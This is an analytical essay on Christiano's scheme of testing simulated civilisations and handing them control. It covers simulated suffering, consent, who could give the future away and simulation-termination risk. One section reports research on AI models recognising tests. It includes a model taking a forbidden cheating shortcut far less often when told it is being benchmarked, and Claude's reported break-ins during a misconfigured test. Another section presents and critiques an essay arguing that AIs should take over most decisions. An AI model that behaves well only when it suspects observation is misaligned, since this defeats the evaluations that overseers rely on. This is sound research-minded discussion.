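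Christiano's operators couldn't copy the main safeguard, which is to simulate a world without computers. They need a society that is close to building advanced AI and can consider running a simulation of its own. Such a society must have computers, so its people can imagine living in a simulation. Medieval villagers would be much less likely to guess that they were simulated, but the operators couldn't ask them whether they would release a simulated civilisation.

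Cannell's engineers also have an easier task because they are testing a design. They can raise thousands of individuals from it and see how many turn out badly, while Christiano's operators have to judge one particular society. Neither method shows directly what a mind would do with a galaxy. One critic of isolating AI in virtual worlds argued that we can't test for the right values because we don't know what they are, although we might recognise some that are surely wrong. A test that only rejected obviously cruel civilisations would still remove some of the worst outcomes, but many that passed could be mean.

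### How well AI models recognise tests

Today's AI models are the only artificial minds whose ability to recognise a test has been measured. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which was which. Each model's score is how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their company's older ones.

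These scores measure what models can do when asked, and they may notice less when nobody asks. The scores also depend on details of the method. Every model rated transcripts written by Claude as more like real use than those written by other models, and differences between the writing models accounted for about 11% of the variation in the ratings. The real-use transcripts came from public sources that may not resemble a company's actual traffic. Still, scores reached 0.83 on an earlier benchmark by Joe Needham and colleagues in 2025, so two different collections of transcripts support the same conclusion.

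Models also say, without being asked, that they might be in a test. Li and colleagues recount that the share of test transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so rose from 20% to 80% during its training. A model may also suspect a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of findings on the later Claude Mythos Preview, reports that researchers examined the model's internal activity and found that it privately considered whether it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its own assessment that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

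For the operators, it matters more whether suspicion changes behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, the model's internal activity suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little idea of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

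In a small experiment by peralice, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut 34% of the time on a task designed to tempt models into cheating. The rate fell to 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected the older Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice called it very tentative. If a simulated society showed a difference like Fable 5.2's, its operators would see about a fifth of the misconduct they should expect after its release.

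Suspicion can also make behaviour worse. In the four break-ins, the test's instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the internet. Someone who thinks that nothing around them is real has less reason to be careful. If a nice society correctly guessed that the operators had made up a simulated people, it might similarly refuse to release them, and the operators would then reject it for guessing correctly.

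The percentages themselves don't carry over to a simulated society. AI models are trained on a great deal of writing about how people test AI, and on both exercises and material from real life, so they can learn to tell the two apart. Simulated people have known only one world, and if their whole history is a test, they have nothing outside the test to compare it with.

People facing a staged decision, by contrast, can compare it with ordinary life. A minister in a simulation of 100,000 people might telephone a cousin in a distant town and get no answer, or find that the scientists can't explain an odd result. Tests that use less computation will have more of these flaws. Experience with AI models suggests that cleverer minds will be better at spotting them.

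The operators have some advantages over AI companies. Once they have learned to read the simulated brains, they can search them for signs of suspicion and discard any run in which people seem to have guessed that they are being tested. Several research groups have changed how AI models behave by strengthening or suppressing the internal activity associated with suspecting a test. Leaving aside whether they should, operators could try the same on a simulated government and see whether it still made the same choice. But the people they tested this way would have altered minds, unlike the people they would release.

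At the hand-over, even people who never suspected a test will learn that somebody was watching and that the watchers have given up their power. Some may wonder whether the new world is another test and keep behaving well for that reason. Otherwise, any good behaviour that depended on possibly being watched could stop once the operators can no longer do anything about it.

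## What would be owed to simulated people and to people alive now

To find a civilisation worth releasing, Christiano's operators would start simulated worlds, halt them, lie to their leaders and discard the failures. This would hurt no one if the simulated people feel nothing, but if any of them do feel, the operators would be treating an enormous number of people terribly to carry out a plan that relies on kindness to strangers.

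### Suffering in a rerun of evolution

The moral case against rerunning evolution goes roughly like this:

1. What a mind feels depends on the processes it carries out, whatever it is made of, so a faithful enough simulation of an animal can suffer as the animal would.
2. Suffering matters wherever it happens, including inside a computer.
3. Natural selection works largely through early death. In a stable population, each pair of parents leaves on average two offspring that survive to breed, however many they produce. The others starve, fall ill, freeze or get eaten.
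4. The operators would run this process until it produced a civilisation, with wars and epidemics along the way, and start again whenever they disliked the result.
5. They would therefore cause suffering on the scale of the Earth's whole history, possibly many times over, and each restart would end every life in that world.

Even leaving insects aside, the number of simulated people who would die young is alarming. Demographers estimate that about 117 billion people have been born on Earth, and nearly half of them died as children. If simulated histories went like ours and the operators needed ten attempts to find a nice civilisation, more than a trillion people would live in them and about half a trillion would die as children. By comparison, a 10% chance of extinction means an expected 800 million deaths among the eight billion people alive today.

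The comparison changes greatly if future people count. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, and the resources of our solar system alone might support trillions of digital minds. Someone who gives those possible lives full weight could accept a great deal of simulated misery to protect them, but that justification isn't open to someone who thinks we owe nothing to people who may never exist.

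A defender could add that the simulated people would otherwise never have lived, and that most of them would presumably be glad to have lived, as most of us are despite our own history. This argument seems fair for people who reach adulthood, but it is much weaker for a fish that is eaten on the day it hatches.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls wrongs of this kind *mind crime*, meaning harm that a computer system does to minds inside itself. He imagined a superintelligent machine that creates conscious simulations of people to learn about human psychology, experiments on them and then deletes them. He thought this could be equivalent to genocide, the word Chalmers had used for switching off a virtual world with conscious inhabitants. Christiano's operators would do much the same thing, although unlike Bostrom's machine they would care a great deal about the people in the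 simulation.

### Whether anybody would be there to suffer

Some philosophers reject the first premise. They think a simulated brain would not feel pain, just as a simulated storm does not get anything wet. Chalmers disagrees and holds that a system with the same internal computational structure as a brain would have the same kind of conscious life.

In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, the philosopher Saad (2023) gives about a 60% chance that large simulations with conscious minds will become feasible, provided that nothing halts technological progress in the next century. By "large" he means at least tens of thousands of interacting minds. If such simulations do become feasible, he gives a 60% chance that people run thousands of them deliberately, a 40% chance that people run thousands without believing that anyone inside is conscious, and a 25% chance that nobody runs them on that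 scale. The figures add up to more than 100% because the first two can both happen. Together, these estimates imply about a 45% chance of large numbers of conscious simulations, and about a 24% chance that people create many of them by mistake. These are one person's guesses, but they make it hard to treat the problem as remote.

Christiano's plan probably needs the simulated people to be conscious, so doubt about whether they would be is only a limited defence of it. If they feel nothing, rerunning evolution hurts nobody, but the operators would be giving the galaxies to a society with no inner life. Saad writes that a bustling galactic civilisation of unconscious machines would arguably be as bad as extinction. To avoid both that outcome and the cruelty of evolving conscious people, the operators would have to evolve the civilisation without consciousness and somehow supply it later.

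His report also lists ways in which a simulation could itself be a catastrophe. Companies might keep virtual workers in states of anxious concentration because this makes them productive, players might run war games with soldiers who can feel pain, and a malicious person could create victims on purpose. Research could also cause a catastrophe, and one of Saad's examples closely resembles Kwa's project. Some philosophers suspect that our moral beliefs are accidents of evolution. To test this, researchers could simulate evolution under many conditions until it produced human-like creatures, then check whether their moral beliefs varied. The results would also show whether Kwa was right that moderately different histories lead to similar values. But measuring how often something happens takes many runs, and each run could contain as much suffering as a whole world.

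He doubts that researchers would resist the temptation. If each run carries only a tiny chance of disaster and helps somebody's career, people will keep starting new ones, even when the combined risk is unacceptable.

Selecting for niceness also raises a problem because being nice in Christiano's sense means being willing to run the scheme, and therefore to rerun evolution. A society that refused because of the suffering involved would fail the test unless it had a gentler way of finding a successor. The operators would then be deleting the more scrupulous societies and releasing one that was willing to put others through the same process.

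### What the remedies would do to the test

The simplest remedy is to simulate less. Operators who began with something like a chimpanzee would avoid simulating hundreds of millions of years of predation, although somebody would have to work out how to build one. Christiano's smaller tests, with 100,000 people and a single decision, involve no predators. But if the operators stage the decision 100 times, they create and discard 10 million people, each of whom lived for perhaps a month after being copied. Whether ending a copy counts as a death is controversial, and some would say that a person whose saved original carries on has lost only a month of memories.

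Removing suffering seems kinder still, and Saad suggests that some experiments could use simulated subjects that are unconscious or have only pleasant experiences. That may work for testing a drug, but it is harder when simulating evolution, since pain seems to have appeared in so many animals because it changes what they do, such as keeping them from walking on a broken leg. Engineers might find a painless signal that has the same effect, but nobody knows whether a signal could reliably override everything else an animal wants without being unpleasant. A people who had never suffered might also lack compassion, which is one of the traits the operators are looking for.

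The operators could interfere less by replacing an animal with an unconscious puppet only for its last minutes, once it is certain to die without further effect on its relatives or rivals. By then its feelings can no longer influence which genes survive, so the replacement should hardly affect how fish evolve. It works badly for people, because dying people talk to their families, and a puppet that could carry on those conversations might have to be conscious too.

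The operators could also preserve the inhabitants of failed runs, for example by slowing the clock, as Chalmers suggests. At a millionth of normal speed, the people inside would live through about 30 seconds in each of our years and notice nothing odd. This postpones the decision about what to do with them without taking away any of the life they would have had, as long as someone eventually speeds the clock up again.

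Nor could the operators plead that full preservation costs too much. Using Cotra's figure for a human brain, running the minds of eight billion people at normal speed for a year takes about 2.5 × 10³² FLOP. Her estimate for evolution, 10⁴¹ FLOP, would keep them going for 400 million years. Anybody who can afford to evolve a civilisation can afford to look after it, at least if the environment is cheap and the population stays the same size. (Looking after all the animals would be another matter.)

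Preserving the societies that fail might even improve the test, unlike making evolution painless. A society that expects a decent life whether or not it passes has less reason to fake good behaviour than one that suspects it will be deleted if it fails. However, an unkind civilisation kept in a computer indefinitely would have some grounds for calling itself a prisoner. At the hand-over, the operators would also lose control of the archive, so the survival of the rejected societies would depend on the society that took over.

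### Deception and consent

Nobody can consent to being created, and we don't usually blame parents for that. Deceiving the simulated people afterwards is harder to excuse. The operators fake the sky and the fossils, then give a government a false report and watch how it responds.

Psychologists also sometimes deceive volunteers. Ethics committees generally allow it when the risk is small and no honest method would work, and they expect the researchers to explain the deception at the end. Unlike those volunteers, the simulated people did not agree to take part in any study and cannot leave. In most runs they would never get an explanation, because the operators would restore the saved copy and try again.

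Asking permission first would spoil the result, because people who know about a test may behave differently. The operators could ask beforehand only whether the society would object to secret experiments in general, and mix that question in with others about research ethics. If the society said it would object, the operators ought to stop, even though they would not yet know whether it was nice.

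Saad mentions that simulated testing could sometimes make consent possible. For example, adult volunteers might agree to have their brains copied and to let the copies forget the agreement. But the copies would be human, so the operators would learn little about aliens from their choices.

In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2024) argue that if we create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and letting them become a threat. A simulated civilisation is a clear example. Confining its people, reading their thoughts and altering their minds to suppress suspicion would make the test safer or more accurate, but each would be a serious wrong if someone did it to us.

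The chosen people might also not want the job. They might prefer to stay in the world they know, and Christiano considered the possibility that moving civilisations into alien worlds would be a "moral catastrophe", though he was sceptical. The operators could at least ask. They would have told these people the truth by then, so an informed refusal would be possible for the first time.

### Why keep control if the successor looks good

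Christiano thought that people should strongly prefer aligned AI even if the operators had found a gentle way to do all this and had a promising civilisation waiting. His reason was option value. People who keep control can reflect for longer and still give it away later, but they usually can't get it back once they have given it away.

A small example shows when this is a good reason to wait. Suppose a future under human control is worth 0.7, while the successor's future has an 80% chance of being worth 1 and a 20% chance of being worth nothing. Handing over today is worth 0.8 on average, which is better than keeping control. But if people could wait until they knew which kind of successor they had, they would hand over only in the good case, for an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94. A 10% risk of extinction during the wait lowers that to about 0.85, which is still better than handing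 over today. Waiting becomes the worse choice once the risk passes about 15%.

The example assumes that waiting brings an answer. If people were just as unsure a century later, they would have taken the risk for nothing. Christiano wrote that no law makes the universe tend towards goodness and that people have to work for it, so the argument depends on their doing that work.

### Deserving care and deserving power

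Christiano worried that compassionate people would confuse whether an AI has experiences that matter morally with whether fulfilling its wishes would make the world better. Either can be true without the other. Someone who argues passionately that we should care about an AI's welfare may end up implying that we should be happy with whatever it chooses to do.

He expected this to get worse because companies will be able to design AI to attract sympathy. They could build an AI that had a corporation's motives and was better than humans at seeming human, and anyone who raised doubts about it would look like a monster. He acknowledged that people can also treat deserving creatures horribly. He recommended finding out what kind of mind one is dealing with and being compassionate while unsure.

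Simulated people would make this distinction harder to maintain. Observers who had watched a society's children grow up, and had then killed several earlier versions of them, would have strong reasons to feel guilty. They might well owe its people safety, an honest account of their history and a generous supply of computers. But even a large debt has limits. Someone who injures a stranger may owe them a house, but can't give them a neighbour's house. Similarly, the observers couldn't repay simulated people with what belongs to others.

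Conversely, a society could be an excellent choice to run the galaxies and still have a complaint about how the operators determined that it was.

### Who could give the future away

Handing control to a simulated civilisation would affect the eight billion people alive now, who have not agreed to it, and everyone who might come after them. Owning the computers that run the simulation doesn't give the operators the right to hand over the planet.

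A government would have more standing to hand over control, but probably still not enough. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that a legislature can't transfer its lawmaking power, because it only holds that power on behalf of the people. Democracies do delegate a great deal to courts, central banks and international bodies, but they can take it back, and a later generation can undo an earlier one's decisions. A worldwide referendum would help, but even a large majority has no obvious right to make a permanent choice for the minority or for people not yet born, who couldn't vote.

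This objection applies equally to the developers whose gamble the hand-over is supposed to avoid. Nobody gave them permission to take a 10% risk with everyone's lives. If a company is about to do that and nobody can stop it, the operators could say they are choosing the less dangerous of two options the public never agreed to. That defence relies on there being an emergency, so it is much weaker than having the authority to act, and it fails if there is time for a vote.

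Some philosophers think replacing humans could be good in itself. Saad describes Derek Shiller's argument that we should engineer humanity's extinction to make room for artificial descendants who would live better lives. Chalmers allowed that there is a case for calling the replacement of all humans objectively good if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity, but he thought it would plausibly be bad from our point of view.

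How the replacement happens seems to matter as much as the result. In one of Saad's imagined futures, pollution and engineered diseases make the outdoors so dangerous that people choose to move their memories and personalities into digital bodies. After a few centuries no biological humans remain, and their successors don't regard this as a tragedy. The species disappears, as in Shiller's proposal, but each person decides for themselves, which nobody could do if control were handed to simulated strangers.

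### A case for handing decisions to AI

The Bentham's Bulldog essay from June 2026 argues much more strongly for giving up human control. Forethought published it as a visiting scholar's personal guest post, so it doesn't represent the organisation's position. The essay argues that AIs could become more virtuous and far more intelligent than people, and quick enough to handle decisions that come too fast for any human. It argues that control should go to AIs that think hard about moral questions and change their minds, since fixing today's values in place would be like letting the ancient Egyptians fix theirs.

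The essay guesses that a future based on a compromise between reasonable moral views would be worth less than a tenth of the best one, and that a future nobody steers by moral argument would be worth less than a tenth of the compromise future. On those guesses, leaving humans in charge would lose more than 99% of the possible value. This depends heavily on there being moral facts that a clever enough mind could find, or at least a compromise that reasonable people would accept. The first is a respectable view. Saad cites a survey of professional philosophers in which 62% favoured moral realism, the view that such facts exist, and 26% rejected it. But someone can believe that moral facts exist without believing that an AI would discover them and act on them.

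Bentham's Bulldog has several answers to the complaint that this would disenfranchise humanity:

- Voters already leave most decisions to representatives.
- Humans could keep the solar system while AIs decided what to do with the distant galaxies, about which few people have strong feelings.
- If digital minds come to outnumber us vastly, keeping humans in charge would disenfranchise far more beings than the hand-over would.

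If simulated people matter enough to deserve votes, operators who create nine billion of them would create a majority over the people alive now, and control could change hands at the next election. Whoever owns the most computers could then create enough voters to win, so it would be strange to give each new simulated person a vote without first limiting who may create them.

The essay agrees with Christiano that more reflection would be valuable, but disagrees about who should do it. It answers the objection that a hand-over is irreversible by arguing that human control can also lock in terrible institutions, and it proposes a legal process through which people could take power back. I don't find this comparison convincing. Humans who keep control can decide later to give it up, but once they hand it to a much more capable AI, they would get it back only if the AI chose to return it.

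Even this essay gives Christiano's scheme very little support. It requires strong evidence of alignment, a record of good decisions in low-stakes settings such as running a company, and "immense cognitive superiority" before AIs take over most decisions. By design, Christiano's aliens would be about as clever as we are and would pursue their own wishes, so they fail the conditions on cognitive superiority and alignment.

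### What surveys have found

Philosophers are divided about digital minds. The 2020 PhilPapers survey had 1,785 participants, all academic philosophers, though not all of them answered the questions on this subject. About 39% of respondents accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems are conscious, and 3% said the same of AI systems at the time. On whether replacing someone's brain with a digital emulation would be survival or death, about 54% chose death and 27% survival. Neither question mentioned minds that evolved inside a computer, and someone who thinks uploading kills the original person could still think it creates a new, fully conscious one.

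Many Americans sympathise with such minds but don't want anyone to make them. The Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to new kinds of minds, collected 3,500 responses from US adults in 2021 and 2023. In the 2023 results, 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, while 69% supported banning its development and 63% supported banning AI that is smarter than humans. These views are quite consistent, since believing that a mind would have rights is a reason not to create it for an experiment.

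Christiano's scheme begins by creating a very large number of sentient digital minds, which most of those respondents wanted to ban. However, supporting a ban isn't quite the same as opposing replacement, and opinions may have changed a good deal since 2023.

### Whether running a simulation could end our own world

The philosopher Greene (2018), in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, argues that if we too live in a simulation, starting one of our own could get us switched off. He is writing about ancestor simulations, in which a civilisation reruns its own history, but the reasoning also bears on Christiano's plan.

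The outermost computer has to do the work for every simulation nested inside it. If researchers run many simulated histories and the people in each begin running many of their own, the demand for computing power grows very quickly. People ordinarily stop a program that does this. The researchers could instead alter the physics so that simulated supercomputers fail, or alter the people so that they lose interest in running simulations, but then the simulation would no longer show what would really have happened. Greene therefore thinks that researchers would quite possibly end a simulated world when its inhabitants were about to start simulating. If we reached that point ourselves, we would have unusually strong evidence that we were in such a world, because we would know that civilisations like ours do run simulations.

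He illustrates the problem with a computer scientist called Margaret, who has written a program that simulates millions of versions of her past. It deletes any version in which the simulated Margaret also runs the program. She would love to see the results, but she may be simulated herself. Suppose running the program is worth 1 if she is the original and −1 if she isn't, and not running it is worth 0.

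Suppose all the Margarets reason alike. If Margaret decides to run the program, the original did too, and there are a million simulated Margarets for every real one. She is then almost certainly simulated, and her decision is worth about −1. If she decides against it, the original probably did too, so there are no simulations and she is safe. Under evidential decision theory, she should therefore leave the program alone.

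Causal decision theory gives a less settled answer. Under this theory, she should run the program if she thinks the chance that this would delete her is below 50%. But her estimate of that chance rises as she becomes surer that she will run it, and falls as she becomes surer that she won't. Some causal theorists conclude that neither choice is stable. Greene thinks running it is intuitively irrational.

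We can't be as certain as Margaret about what our simulators would do, if we have any. Greene replies that we don't need to be, because scientists shouldn't run an experiment that might destroy us unless the chance of destruction is exceedingly small. If being destroyed is *L* times as bad as the experiment is good, running it makes sense only when that chance is below 1 / (1 + *L*). If *L* is a million, the limit is about one in a million.

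This rule suits an experiment done out of curiosity. Christiano's operators would be trying to escape a 10% risk of extinction, so they could reasonably accept more danger. If the successor's future is worth 0.95, handing over control still beats the expected 0.9 from keeping it, as long as the chance of a shutdown is below about 5%. Keeping control might not be safe either. Saad points out that simulators could end a world because it was about to create a superintelligence that might escape, or because it contained too much suffering, which rerunning evolution would add to.

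Greene considers the objection that every technology uses computing power, so his argument would forbid progress in general. He answers that the demands of other technologies are bounded and predictable, while simulations inside simulations grow without limit unless somebody stops them. That distinction helps Christiano a little, because the operators in his proposal would keep demand bounded by running one world at a time and halting it before its people could run one of their own. But Greene would count this as bad news, because if we programme our simulations to stop just before that stage, we should suspect that someone has programmed our world the same way.

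Some replies question whether simulators would mind. Slate Star Codex's *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019) argues that people who simulate universes have probably wondered whether they are simulated themselves, and would expect any realistic civilisation to do the same. For them to panic about it would be like panicking when a simulated society invented science or religion. This is a good answer to the fear that merely discussing the subject is dangerous, but it doesn't address the resources that nested simulations would use. Other critics of Greene come closer to addressing this. They think simulators would want to know what happens when a society starts building simulations, and would probably allow as many layers as they had the resources to run. Simulators who suspected they were simulated might even end worlds that seemed unlikely to discover that they were simulations.

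In *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019), Turchin, Batin and colleagues think that the most likely kinds of simulation are those that model the arrival of advanced AI or a global catastrophe, and that the simulators will switch them off once they have seen the result. They expect nearly all the likely kinds to end within hundreds of years. If we live in one of these, refusing to run a simulation of our own would gain us little time.

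Christiano's causal argument, that willingness to release others might win us our own release, is a reason to run the scheme, whereas Greene's is a reason not to. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that we have a 50% chance of being in a simulation, and that handing over control is worth 0.4 if we are outside. Let a fraction *x* of simulators be judges of Christiano's kind, who release willing civilisations and discard the rest. The others are researchers of the kind Greene fears, who end any world that starts a simulation and leave the rest alone, with futures worth 0.9. Running the scheme is then worth 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5*x*, and refusing is worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9(1 − *x*). Running it is better only if *x* is above about 74%, and nobody has evidence about *x*.
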